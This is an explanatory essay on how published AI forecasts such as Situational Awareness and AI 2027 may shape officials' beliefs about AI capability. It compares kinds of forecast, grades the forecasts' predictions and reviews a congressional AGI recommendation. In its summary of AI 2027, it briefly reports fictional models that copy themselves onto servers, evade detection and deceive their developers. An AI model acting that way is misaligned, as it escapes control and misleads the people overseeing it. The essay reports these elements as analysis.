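# How published AI scenarios shape what governments believe AI can do

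## What a forecasting scenario is and how it could change an official's mind

A forecasting scenario is a dated, step-by-step story of how AI will develop, presented as likely or plausible. The best-known recent examples are *Situational Awareness*, a long essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner (June 2024), and *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). In both, AI overtakes people at most intellectual work within a few years.

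An official who reads or hears about a forecasting scenario may change their view of near-term capability, meaning what AI systems can do now or will do within about five years. Governments buy equipment, write export rules and judge their rivals partly on the basis of these views. An overestimate is a belief that a system can do more than it really can, or will do it sooner or more reliably than it really will. It may lead a ministry to rely on tools that fail or to arm itself against a threat that does not exist. An underestimate may leave the ministry with no defences or plan for a real capability. Whether scenarios move officials in either direction is an empirical question, and it is hard to ask without defining some terms.

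### Four ways to answer one question about the future

Take the question of when AI will take over the writing of software at the leading AI companies.

A forecasting scenario presents a forecast as a story. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, retold its story on the AXRP podcast episode *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). In early 2027, a fictional American company comes close to automating all of its coding. China steals the trained model, and the AI systems improve themselves so fast that they go from automating coding to far outclassing people in about a year.

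A probability forecast gives the chance that something will happen by a certain date, without telling a story around it. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the same scenario, defines an "Automated Coder" in its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) as the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for the work. Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, gave a 50% chance that this would happen by mid-2028.

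Trend extrapolation projects a measured trend into the future. METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems, tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how many hours a skilled person would need. That length doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, estimates that at this pace agents could complete week-long tasks by the late 2020s, or by early 2027 if a recent acceleration persisted. Language models drafted most of the review's prose, and the researchers checked it. Trend extrapolation assumes that the trend will continue, so it cannot predict a plateau or a breakthrough.

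A planning scenario is a situation that planners choose to test preparations because it is plausible and demanding, whether or not it is likely. A scenario on the software question might suppose that in March 2028 a foreign company has replaced its programmers with AI, and its government has set the system to work on military code. The ministry would then have to decide what to do in the first thirty days. The scenario's writers need not believe that March 2028 is the probable date. Sarma and colleagues want governments to use AI forecasts in roughly this way.

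Specialists mostly use the word "scenario" on its own for something close to the planning kind. The IPCC (2007), the United Nations climate panel, defines scenarios as alternative pictures of the future with no assigned likelihood, not predictions or forecasts. Spaniol and Rowland (2018), in *Defining scenario*, searched the literature on scenario planning for sentences of the form "a scenario is", kept 77 definitions and counted the words in them. Their composite definition is a possible and plausible story about the future, shaped by outside forces, that belongs to a set of meaningfully different alternatives. *Scenario forecasting*, from an OTexts forecasting textbook, adds that any one scenario in such a set may have a low probability.

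*AI 2027* fits this description only in part. It is a story its authors found plausible, but their stated goal was "predictive accuracy". Its two endings branch from the same premises, and in neither does the technology come late. The page that states the goal also compares the work to the US military's war games about a conflict over Taiwan, which are planning in the ordinary sense. A defence planner could therefore read *AI 2027* as a demanding case to test plans against, while a minister reads it as a prediction of what will happen in 2027.

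The more detail a story like this contains, the less likely it is that all of it will come true. If a story makes ten independent claims and each has an 80 per cent chance of coming true, the chance that all ten do is about 11 per cent. Lifland accepts the point, and told AXRP that the team tried to give its most likely view on the main matters, such as timing and government involvement, but then had to fill in particulars it thought unlikely. He put the specific goals that the story gives its AI systems at perhaps 10 or 20 per cent.

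But a writer who picked the likeliest event at every step would also go wrong. Lifland gives the example of a startling event with a 3 per cent chance of happening in any month. A month-by month story built from the likeliest events would never include it, although the chance of it happening at least once in three years is about two in three. Because scenario writers have to balance these competing pressures, a reader cannot work out from the text how probable an event is.

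Lifland and his co-authors accepted the drawbacks of detail partly for their readers. Lifland said a scenario feels "more pressing or real" than an abstract argument. He was describing his aim, not a measured effect.

### AGI, superintelligence and their dates

Most of these texts center on two milestones. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most cognitive work. Superintelligence is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive tasks.

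Definitions of AGI vary widely. Sarma and colleagues list eight, including systems that do most economically valuable work as well as people, systems that match the best professionals at virtually every cognitive task, and systems that change society as much as the Industrial Revolution did. The choice of definition moves the forecast date by decades. In a 2023 survey they cite, AI researchers' median answer was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. An official who hears that "experts expect AGI" in some year learns little without knowing which definition they mean.

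The year itself can also mean two things. The modal year is the single most likely year for an event. The median year is the one by which the event is as likely as not to have happened. Forecasts of new technology usually have a long tail, since an arrival can slip by decades but cannot come before today, and the tail pulls the median away from the mode. Here is a made-up forecast for the arrival of AGI, as somebody might have drawn it up in 2025:

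| Year of arrival | Chance | Chance of arrival by the end of the period |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 6% | 6% |
| 2027 | 14% | 20% |
| 2028 | 11% | 31% |
| 2029 | 9% | 40% |
| 2030 | 7% | 47% |
| 2031 | 6% | 53% |
| 2032–2035 | 17% | 70% |
| 2036–2045 | 16% | 86% |
| Later or never | 14% | 100% |

The forecaster's most likely single year for AGI (the mode) is 2027, and the median is 2031. The forecaster also sees an 80 per cent chance that AGI will not have arrived by the end of 2027, so a ministry that plans on the modal year is planning on something the forecaster considers unlikely. If it uses the median instead and puts off its preparations until 2031, it ignores a 40 per cent chance that AGI arrives by the end of 2029.

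The actual forecast had this shape. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by one of the co-authors, Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by publication. The story stayed in 2027 because that was still his modal year, and because changing it "would be annoying". AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* reports that Lifland's median for AGI was 2031. It also criticizes several newspapers for comparing the team's old modal year with newer medians, which exaggerated how far the forecasts had moved. A forecaster using the table above could say "2027" one year and "2031" the next without changing the forecast, by reporting the mode first and then the median.

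### What "AI can do it" may mean

A capability claim combines a date with a description of what the system is supposed to be able to do. A true description easily turns into a false one. One example is the claim that AI can find security flaws in software, illustrated below with invented figures.

Test capability is what a system achieves on benchmarks or in controlled evaluations. Suppose a test contains 1,000 pieces of code, half of which have a flaw. The system flags 90 per cent of the flawed pieces and wrongly flags 10 per cent of the sound ones, so 450 of its 500 warnings are right, and "AI finds nine flaws in ten" is a fair headline.

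Fielded capability is what a system does reliably when its users run it under real conditions. A defence ministry now runs the same system over 10,000 pieces of its own code, of which one in a hundred has a flaw. The system still catches 90 of the 100 flaws, but it also flags 990 sound pieces. The staff therefore receive 1,080 warnings and have to check an average of twelve to find one real flaw. This share of false alarms is higher than in the test because flaws are rarer in the ministry's code, even though the model performs just as well. If the office has few people to do the checking, most of the flaws go unfixed. A system that confirms each flaw by triggering it in a copy of the program gets rid of most false alarms, so its field result may come close to its test result.

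Military effect is a change in what a force can achieve against an opponent who reacts. Suppose the tool works well and a cyber command wants to disable an enemy's radar network. The command needs a flaw in software that the enemy uses and the attackers can reach, and the flaw must stay unrepaired until the day of the operation. The enemy may run a similar tool over its own code and fix the flaw first, or may switch to spare radars within the hour. Either response would leave the attack without military effect, even though the claim about finding flaws was correct in the laboratory and in the office.

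There is evidence that AI systems perform worse in use than on tests. Sarma and colleagues report that outside evaluators often measure substantially lower scores than developers announce, and that test questions leak into training data. They also describe a randomised trial by METR in which experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer with AI tools than without them, but believed the tools had made them 20 per cent faster. The tools date from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current systems. The programmers' misjudgement is more telling, because users' enthusiasm is the sort of evidence that reaches officials. *AI 2027* describes the AI agents of mid-2025 as "impressive in theory" but unreliable in practice, so even a scenario of very fast progress distinguishes test performance from performance in use.

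A careful reader can also discount a scenario too much. Electrification took two to four decades to raise productivity across American manufacturing, but software spreads through the internet at once. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old delays will hold for AI. They add that a dangerous capability can matter before anyone deploys it widely. An attacker may need only one skilled team with one working method.

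### From the scenario to the decision

For a scenario to shape policy, an official must encounter it, change their beliefs because of it, and make a different decision as a result. Any of these steps can fail. People who already expect rapid progress are more likely to read the scenario, and their beliefs have little room to change. An official who is convinced may lack the money or authority to act. An official may also decide first and cite the scenario afterwards as a respectable reason. Establishing that the scenario mattered would require knowing that the decision would have been different without it, which nobody can observe.

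An official may also not read the scenario itself, but hear about it through a staff briefing, a newspaper article, a witness at a hearing, or a tabletop exercise in which players take the parts of governments and companies. Qualifications get lost in the retelling. AI Futures Project complained that the *Guardian*, *Inc.* and the *Daily Mirror* had implied that its authors were confident about 2027, which they say they never were. An official who knew the scenario only from the press would have met a firmer claim than the original. A tabletop exercise can leave out the scenario's argument altogether, because the organisers decide what the AI can do and the players spend the day acting on it.

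The same belief can also arise without a scenario, most obviously from what company leaders say. On 6 March 2025 the AI developer Anthropic answered the US government's request for comments on its AI Action Plan by predicting that "powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027" (quoted by Sarma and colleagues). Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* explains that "powerful" here means, among other things, smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, and argues that the prediction will probably fail. *AI 2027* appeared four weeks after Anthropic's comments, and its opening page cites the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic as expecting AGI within five years. The scenario is therefore only one possible reason a Washington official in spring 2025 might have expected AGI by 2027.

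Product releases can also change an official's mind. Sarma and colleagues count four major new models from four companies in 25 days at the end of 2025. Incidents can have the same effect, even when they are misleading. In January 2026, a social network supposedly populated by more than a million AI agents caught the public's attention before security researchers found that people were directing most of the activity. Intelligence reports on a rival's programme may influence an official more than anything published, but outsiders cannot read them.

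Officials' views may also shape scenarios. *AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people, dozens of them specialists in AI governance. If some of those people advise officials, similarities between the scenario and official thinking could have originated in government. Forecasts can affect officials indirectly too. Optimistic ones attract money and talent, as Sarma and colleagues point out, and may speed up the progress they describe. An official who then notices that progress forms an accurate belief partly because of a forecast he or she never read.

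No single kind of evidence covers every step from a forecast to an official's belief, a decision and its consequences. A forecast's track record shows whether an official who believed it would have been right, but not whether any official believed it. Citations in speeches and official documents prove that a text reached an office, but it may have persuaded the speaker or only been used to support a view they already held. Surveys record what officials believe at a given date, usually without the cause. Experiments that give a scenario to a randomly chosen half of the participants can isolate its effect on belief, though mostly among people with no decision to make. Exercises involve real officials but seldom have a comparison group. Reports from the field can show whether deployed systems are as capable as officials believe. Researchers can use strategic models to work out what a state would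 sensibly do if it held a mistaken belief, but not how often states hold one. Only historical cases cover the full sequence from alarming forecast to decision to consequence. There are few of them, and in each the decision-makers were also weighing things other than the forecast.

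## What the best-known scenarios claimed and how the claims have fared

*Situational Awareness* and *AI 2027* both describe AI systems taking over the work of AI researchers in or around 2027, and national security agencies playing a growing part after that. The two use different reasoning to reach that date. Both also make claims about earlier dates, and by October 2026 enough of those dates had passed to check the claims.

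### Situational Awareness

Aschenbrenner (2024), a former OpenAI employee, got his date in *Situational Awareness* by extending trends. He measured progress in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. He estimated that the computing power that went into leading models was growing by about half an order of magnitude a year, or roughly threefold, and that better algorithms were adding as much again. Together the two trends amount to a factor of ten each year, or 10,000 over four years. He expected further gains from what he called "unhobbling", meaning tools, prompting techniques and other changes that turn a chatbot into an agent able to carry out tasks.

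Aschenbrenner connected these numbers to AGI by comparing GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4, released four years later, to a smart high-school student. He projected another jump of the same size by 2027 and called AGI by that year "strikingly plausible". Axios, in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024), quoted his more specific claim that models could do the work of an AI researcher by 2027.

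Aschenbrenner expected an "intelligence explosion" to come next, in which hundreds of millions of these systems could work on AI research at once and compress a decade of algorithmic progress into a year or less. At half an order of magnitude a year, a decade's progress is a 100,000-fold gain in efficiency. Superintelligence would follow and give the first country to reach it a decisive military advantage. He thought American companies were guarding their secrets so badly that China could take them, and he predicted that the US government would have some form of AGI project by 2027 or 2028.

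### AI 2027

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked at OpenAI, published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025 with the forecaster Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean and the blogger Scott Alexander, who rewrote the text to make it readable. They wrote the story one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw that draft away and started again.

AI 2027 supports its dates with two calculations. One estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do any coding task that the best engineer at a leading company can do, only faster and more cheaply. It starts from METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI systems can complete, judged by how long the tasks take a skilled person. That length had been doubling about every four months since 2024. If the doublings kept getting faster, AI systems would by March 2027 succeed four times out of five on software tasks that take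 a skilled person years. The calculation then allows for the gap between METR's tasks and real work.

The other calculation covers the time from the superhuman coder to superintelligence. For each stage, AI 2027 estimates how long human researchers would need by themselves, then shortens the estimate to allow for help from AI. In an invented example, a stage that would take people ten years takes six months if AI makes research twenty times as fast. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027, an AI that beats people at every part of AI research in August, and superintelligence in December.

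AI 2027 expresses the help from AI as a "progress multiplier". With a multiplier of 1.5, the fictional company OpenBrain makes as much algorithmic progress in a week as it would otherwise make in a week and a half. OpenBrain reaches 1.5 in early 2026, 3 in January 2027, 10 in June and about 50 in September. The multiplier applies only to algorithms, which account for about half of all AI progress according to the scenario. Computing power keeps growing at its usual rate, so a multiplier of 10 speeds up overall progress only about fivefold.

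The story's first claims about hacking are modest. The company's model of late 2025 is good at hacking, and could also give terrorists substantial help with a biological weapon. Its successor of January 2027 might be able to break into servers, install copies of itself and avoid detection. A month later, officials learn that this model is only slightly worse at hacking than the best humans and that thousands of copies can run at once. China then steals it, and the United States responds with cyberattacks that do little damage.

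Officials in the story react late and then very strongly. The Department of Defense starts giving OpenBrain more contracts in late 2026, but procurement rules slow the work. By February 2027, AI has moved from fifth to second on the administration's list of priorities. By August, the White House has plans to seize other companies' data centres for OpenBrain, and the Pentagon is working on a plan to attack Chinese ones. In AI Futures Project's summary, the two endings divide when company leaders and senior defence officials must decide whether to slow down. They have frightening but speculative evidence that the AI is deceiving them, and China is only months behind.

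Kokotajlo and colleagues warned that their forecast was much better grounded up to the end of 2026 than after it. Up to then, it mostly extends existing trends in a straight line. From 2027 it depends on AI speeding up its own development, which they thought could plausibly happen up to five times faster or slower than they described. Most of the events that would interest a defence ministry happen in this later period.

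### AI 2040: Plan A

In July 2026, much of the same group published a second scenario through AI Futures Project. *AI 2040: Plan A* calls itself "primarily a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the United States and China make a deal in 2029 to avoid a race. AI research becomes public, dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and superintelligence is delayed until 2040. The group does not expect governments to adopt the plan, but it stands by its account of what would happen if they did.

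The follow-up to *AI 2027* says companies will probably build AI smarter than people within one to ten years. A hurried reader could miss this and take the 2040 in the new title to mean that the forecast for superintelligence has moved back thirteen years.

### What the critics said

In August 2024, Lawfare, a website about law and national security, published Trent Kannegieter's *AI Timelines and National Security*, a detailed reply to Aschenbrenner. Kannegieter (2024) identified four "leaps of faith" in Aschenbrenner's argument.

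Aschenbrenner compared GPT-4 to a high-school student and argued that another jump as large as the one from GPT-2 to GPT-4 could reach the level of an AI researcher. But high-school students could do many jobs that GPT-4 could not, even though most could not write verse as well as it did. If these abilities do not fit on one scale, another jump of the same size need not reach the level of an AI researcher, even if the computing trend continues exactly as Aschenbrenner projected.

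Kannegieter also denied that language models could reason about unfamiliar problems. He pointed to ARC, a set of abstract visual puzzles on which the best model then scored 43 per cent and people averaged 84. In July 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, verified a score of 97.5 per cent on the original puzzles for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. The earlier gap is therefore no longer evidence that models cannot cope with the disorder of real work, though solving the puzzles does not settle whether they can.

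His other two objections concerned training data and invented answers. Good public text might run out around 2028, and much expertise has never been written down. Models also state falsehoods with confidence, and a research agent that builds on its own errors soon produces nothing of value. An agent that gets 99 per cent of its steps right, and never notices a mistake, will complete a hundred-step task without error only 37 per cent of the time. The severity of this problem depends mainly on whether agents learn to catch their mistakes. Kannegieter thought all four problems might be solvable, but not by 2027.

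He cared about the date because of what governments might do if they believed it. An official who thought only three years were left could justify nationalising laboratories or shutting out foreign researchers, while ten more years would allow time for safety research and for building trust between states. He also noted that Aschenbrenner was raising money for an investment fund based on the same thesis. That gave Aschenbrenner a reason to want the forecast believed, though it does not show that the forecast was wrong.

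The best-known alternative to these scenarios is *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI with electricity and the internet, which changed societies deeply but gradually. They distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a useful product and getting organisations to change how they work, and they expect the last to take decades, especially where errors are dangerous. AI could improve a good deal on tests without contradicting their argument, which is about what happens after a method is invented. The argument is weaker against *AI 2027*, where the decisive changes take place inside one company that adopts its own tools at once.

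The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which a large group of scientists wrote with the backing of some thirty governments, does not choose between these accounts. According to the report, progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow down, continue at its recent rate or accelerate sharply, as it does in *AI 2027*.

### What the authors now expect

On 22 November 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note to the top of *AI 2027* saying that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were later. Anyone in government who read the page in its first seven months did not see that note. Lifland's median for the superhuman coder had been 2030. The group's model gave December 2028, but he had added time for possible mistakes in the model. In July 2025, the group made changes to the model that moved its median a year and a half later.

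The forecast dates have since moved earlier again. In April 2026 AI Futures Project moved Kokotajlo's median for the "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is slightly easier to reach than the superhuman coder, so their dates are not exactly comparable. In August the group reported that its forecasts had moved slightly earlier still.

The August update also includes a simple calculation that shows where such a date comes from. AI Futures Project starts with "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help, so the group tracks uplift minus one and assumes it doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo put present uplift at 2, the doubling time at five months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one must therefore grow from 1 to 19, which takes about four and a quarter doublings, or 21 months,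 and gives a date around May 2028.

Small changes to the inputs change the date substantially. If Kokotajlo's other numbers stay the same, starting from an uplift of 1.2 lengthens the wait to about 33 months, until spring 2029, while a doubling time of three and a half months shortens it to 15 months, until late 2027. Both alternative inputs have some support in the evidence the update cites. The group found it encouraging that two other methods, using revenue and METR's task lengths, gave similar dates, but the same people chose the inputs for all three. They acknowledged that they might have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views.

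The forecasts are now also conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so they leave out regulation and any other deliberate slowdown. A government that reads them as plain predictions will miss that its own decisions could change the date. Even under this condition, the range of possible dates is wide. Brendan Halstead, who joined Kokotajlo and Lifland in making the forecasts, gave a 60 per cent chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 and 80 per cent by January 2035.

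### The scorecard

Most of the grading comes from people with a stake in the result. *AI 2027* graded its own predictions for 2025 in February 2026 and revised the assessment in August. Two posts on the Effective Altruism Forum graded *Situational Awareness*. Jamie Harris wrote the earlier one, *How did Leopold do* (2026), and handed the analysis to Claude, Anthropic's AI model. The later one, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), is by someone who runs a website that tracks the same predictions and who also relied heavily on Claude. Neither post is an independent audit, and both leave part of the judgement to a product of the industry under review. Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, provides an outside check on revenue.

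The table below combines these gradings with the scenarios' own text. "Open" means that the deadline has not passed.

| Claim | Due | What happened | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agents sometimes save hours or days of work (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2025 | Programmers took them up quickly | On time |
| 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2025 | Best score 74.5% | Late |
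| Models outpace many college graduates (*Situational Awareness*) | 2025–26 | About 83% on a benchmark of office work | On time in tests |
| AI makes algorithmic progress 1.9 times as fast (*AI 2027*) | End of 2026 | Estimates conflict; the authors think they are behind | Probably late |
| Leading company earns at a rate of $55 billion a year (*AI 2027*) | End of 2026 | Over $40 billion by August 2026 | On time or early |
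| AI revenue reaches a rate of $100 billion a year (*Situational Awareness*) | Mid-2026 | At most $60 billion in March 2026 | Probably late |
| Leading model is a good hacker (*AI 2027*) | Late 2025 | Strong as an aid to human hackers | On time |
| China begins to nationalise AI research (*AI 2027*) | Mid-2026 | No sign of it by August 2026 | Missed |
| Open-source models fade (*Situational Awareness*) | No exact date | They trail the best by three to six months | Wrong so far |
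| AI does the work of an AI researcher (*Situational Awareness*) | 2027 | Strong at coding; full research projects not shown by mid-2026 | Open |
| US government AGI project (*Situational Awareness*) | 2027–28 | None by mid-2026 | Open |

#### Overall pace

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) compares the actual pace of progress with the pace implied by the scenario's numerical predictions. If the scenario allowed six months for a gain that took twelve, the pace on that measure is 50 per cent. The average across individual predictions was 75 per cent, but seven of the fifteen concerned computing power. Averaging by category, to keep computing power from dominating the result, gave about 65 per cent.

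In August they raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent. Part of the increase may come from the method, since they had dropped several older predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025. One of those, the score on SWE-bench Verified, had been among their clearest misses. Even so, these figures are hard to read as a failure of the whole scenario, because a world that moves at three-quarters of the pace of *AI 2027* is changing very quickly.

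The authors listed several other errors. They had expected the leading American company to be three to nine months ahead of its competitors, but in February they estimated the lead at two months at most. Their largest numerical error was about public attention to AI, which had not risen at all in the survey they had chosen to measure it.

#### Coding and research

METR's measurements of task length should be the best independent check on *AI 2027*'s claims about coding, but the result depends on which forecast they are compared with. The length of task that AI completes 80 per cent of the time was growing at 1.04 times the pace in a typical run of the authors' 2025 model that reaches the superhuman coder in March 2027. It was growing at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve printed in *AI 2027*, because the authors had drawn that curve wrongly.

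This check will also soon stop working. For *AI 2027* to be on schedule, its authors say, AI would have to complete three-week tasks (about 120 hours of work) with 80 per cent reliability by the end of 2026. METR considers its own results unreliable above 16 hours because its current set has too few tasks harder than that. The test therefore could not reliably distinguish a model that reached the predicted level from one that fell well short of it but still exceeded 16 hours.

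How much AI speeds up research is even harder to establish. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, programmers became slower when they used AI. A later METR study found that AI made them between 1.04 and 1.2 times as fast, but METR suspected this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's surveys of its own staff gave higher figures. In September 2025 a group of heavy users gave a median estimate of 1.25 times, and in April 2026 the average estimate for a newer model was 4 times. These are impressions from employees of the company that sells the models, and METR's earlier trial showed that programmers can badly misjudge their own speed.

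Faster coding also speeds up research by less than it speeds up coding. METR (2026) illustrated this with a standard formula from economics, *U* = *M*^*β*, where *M* is the factor by which the output of code rises, *β* is the share of working time that goes into coding, and *U* is the factor by which a researcher's output rises. The formula assumes that only coding gets faster. If researchers spend half their time on code and produce eight times as much of it, their output rises by a factor of about 2.8, the square root of eight. If they produce twice as much code, their output rises by a factor of about 1.4.

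By this formula, a 1.9-fold gain from coding alone would require about 3.6 times as much code. The multiplier in *AI 2027* is harder to reach because it also counts the time researchers spend waiting for experiments to run. Its authors judge this part of their forecast to be behind schedule, mainly because they now think AI was helping less at the start of 2025 than they had assumed. The estimates differ too much to support a much firmer conclusion than that this part is probably late.

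#### Revenue

Money is easier to count. OpenAI's revenue had reached a rate of about $20 billion a year by the end of 2025, against the $18 billion in *AI 2027*. You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, put it at over $40 billion in late August 2026. Steady percentage growth from $18 billion to the predicted $55 billion at the end of 2026 would have passed through about $37 billion at that point, so the forecast was on schedule or slightly behind events. (The scenario also gives $35 billion for 2026, but that is the total for the whole year.)

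Aschenbrenner's forecast of $100 billion in revenue was more ambitious. Harris called it Aschenbrenner's clearest miss, and a commenter replied that being wrong by less than a factor of two was not bad for a forecast nearly two years old. Harris's figure also dates from March, and revenue was growing fast. Anthropic's revenue rate more than tripled in the first quarter of 2026.

Revenue is better evidence of usefulness than a test score, because it shows that customers find AI worth paying for. But it is weak evidence of whether the same systems would work for an army whose opponent is trying to make them fail.

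#### Cyber operations

In February, the *AI 2027* team wrote that AI gave human hackers strong help, but that it was unclear how well AI could hack on its own. By August, the team considered AI agents a threat to the companies that build them. *AI 2027* had assumed that by mid-2026 the leading company could protect itself against major criminal groups and disloyal staff. The team now doubted that OpenAI or Anthropic had reached that level of security, because neither was secure against current AI agents.

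If that is right, the scenario was too optimistic about defence, and an official who dismissed its cyber chapters as science fiction would have underestimated the danger. The scenario's larger claims, such as a model that nearly matches the best human hackers and China's theft of that model, are set in early 2027, so it is too early to judge them.

#### Governments

The scenarios' claims about China have fared worst. In *AI 2027*, Chinese leaders commit fully to AI in mid-2026, begin to nationalise research and direct most new chips to one enormous site. The August update treats this as more of a miss. Its writers, who noted that they are not experts on China, thought they would have heard of so large a change. *AI 2027* also put the best Chinese models about six months behind the American leader, close to the seven months found in a later comparison.

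Aschenbrenner expected open-source models, which anyone can download and run, to fall behind as American companies guarded their methods. The two-year scorecard marks this as his one clear error, since Chinese open models were only three to six months behind in mid-2026. The error matters for his advice to lock up the best models, because doing so only delays a rival who can download something nearly as good a few months later. Commenters on the scorecard objected that a lead of months might still drive an arms race, and its author conceded that "clear" was debatable.

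These misses all concern the decisions of national leaders, which can't be forecast from measured trends the way computing power or revenue can. The scenarios' claims about what the Chinese and US governments will do therefore have the weakest support, although they bear most directly on defence policy. They are also the hardest to grade, and any scorecard gives too much weight to numerical claims.

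### How expert panels have done

Expert panels, which a government might prefer if the scenarios ran somewhat ahead of events, have made mistakes in both directions. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey that asked people at the start of 2025 to predict the year's results. Respondents expected a top score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, but the best model reached 81. They also expected the leading companies' revenue to be only about half of what it turned out to be.

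The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a standing panel of AI experts and "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting contests. *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that both groups raised their expectations of how much AI will affect the world by 2040 in the nine months before a survey in April and May 2026. In another 2026 report, *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the institute took recent benchmark results as a sign that its median expert considerably underestimates progress.

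That finding should worry a ministry that regards the expert median as the safe choice. But it shows only that experts underestimate how well AI will do on benchmarks, not that they are equally wrong about how soon it will be dependable in a hospital or a headquarters. A planner could reasonably expect test scores to rise faster than the median expert predicts and still allow years for systems to become reliable in use.

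### Too soon, or already here

One error an official may make by taking *AI 2027* literally is to expect a capability too soon. Somebody who in 2025 counted on a superhuman coder by March 2027 may be wrong by a year, or by several. A ministry that prepared for that date would then have spent money early and perhaps neglected something more urgent, but much of the preparation would still be useful, such as better protection for computer networks against attackers who arrive in 2029.

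The other error is to believe that a capability already exists when it does not. A commander who thinks today's agents can plan an operation without supervision may cut the staff who would have caught their mistakes. The harm comes as soon as the system fails, and later progress in AI will not undo it. The scorecard does not protect against this error, because even if events are moving at 75 per cent of the scenario's pace, there may or may not be an AI agent fit for a particular headquarters.

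Officials can also make the opposite mistake of underestimating what models can do. An official who in 2026 still relied on Kannegieter's puzzle scores from 2024 would believe that models lack an ability they have since shown in tests. Secrecy could have the same effect. In *AI 2027*, the company keeps its January 2027 model to itself, and only a few dozen officials know what it can do, while most of the government continues to underestimate the pace of progress.

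The remedies differ too. A ministry can correct an error about dates by following the published measures and revising its plans as they change. To find out what AI can do now, it needs to get access to the newest systems, try them on its own work, and have its own staff check the results.

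## What officials have said, cited and recommended

If *Situational Awareness* or *AI 2027* changed what officials believe about AI, some of them should have said so in public or begun to repeat what they had read. Such statements are easy to find, but they differ greatly in how strongly they suggest influence. The evidence is strongest when an official names the scenario, and weaker when an official repeats a claim that few others were making, such as that AI will soon carry out AI research by itself. Most often, an official only says something that fits the scenario and that many people were saying anyway.

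Remarks by American officials about beating China are usually weak evidence that a published AI scenario influenced them, because officials have talked about competition with China in this way for over a decade, whatever the technology. Hass (2026) played clips of two members of President Trump's cabinet on *The Beijing Brief*, a Brookings Institution podcast. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said that the United States could not lose "the AI arms race". Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that China was "trailing substantially", which is hard to reconcile with *AI 2027*, where China is only months behind.

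A phrase in an official's speech is evidence that the official has read a scenario only if readers use it more often than non-readers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three in ten officials have read a scenario, and that six in ten readers but only two in ten non-readers use a certain phrase in speeches. Hearing the phrase then raises the chance that the speaker has read the scenario from 30 to 56 per cent. If nine in ten of both groups use the phrase, the chance stays at 30 per cent. Even an official who has read the scenario may not believe it.

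### The commission's "Manhattan Project"

On 19 November 2024, five months after Aschenbrenner's essay, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission published its annual report. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study relations with China. According to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, the report made 32 recommendations. The first was that Congress should fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to AGI.

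The commission defined AGI as AI that is at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and would also "usurp the sharpest human minds at every task". The first part is close to the usual meaning of AGI but the second is close to superintelligence, so two members of Congress could support the recommendation while thinking of quite different systems.

The commission asked for long contracts with AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and for a "DX" rating from the Secretary of Defense. Hyperdimensional, a newsletter on AI policy, explained that the rating would put the project first in the queue for whatever it needed, including Nvidia's chips, space in existing data centres and industrial transformers, but would not let the government seize anything. The case for the rating depends heavily on when AGI arrives. The rating would make other buyers wait for equipment that brought the country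 no military advantage if AGI were decades away, but a government might regret refusing it if AGI were three years away and decisive. The commission's recommendation did not include a forecast of when AGI would arrive.

The commission gave hardly any argument for its proposed Manhattan Project-style AGI program either. Hyperdimensional found no justification for it in the report of nearly 800 pages, and no mention of AGI or the Manhattan Project outside the recommendation. The report does have a chapter on technological competition with China. In a passage quoted in The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*, the commission called the two countries "neck and neck", with the leader depending on the technology. That judgement covers many technologies and does not show that China was trying to build AGI.

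One of the commissioners, Jacob Helberg, who also advised the head of the software company Palantir, nevertheless told Reuters that "China is racing towards AGI". Critics found no evidence of this in the report. China's best-known statement of its ambitions, a 2017 State Council plan, aims for world leadership in AI by 2030, but its targets concern the size of the industry and the rules governing it. The critics admitted that an old public plan is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders privately want now, but they thought a commission asking for a race should have had better evidence.

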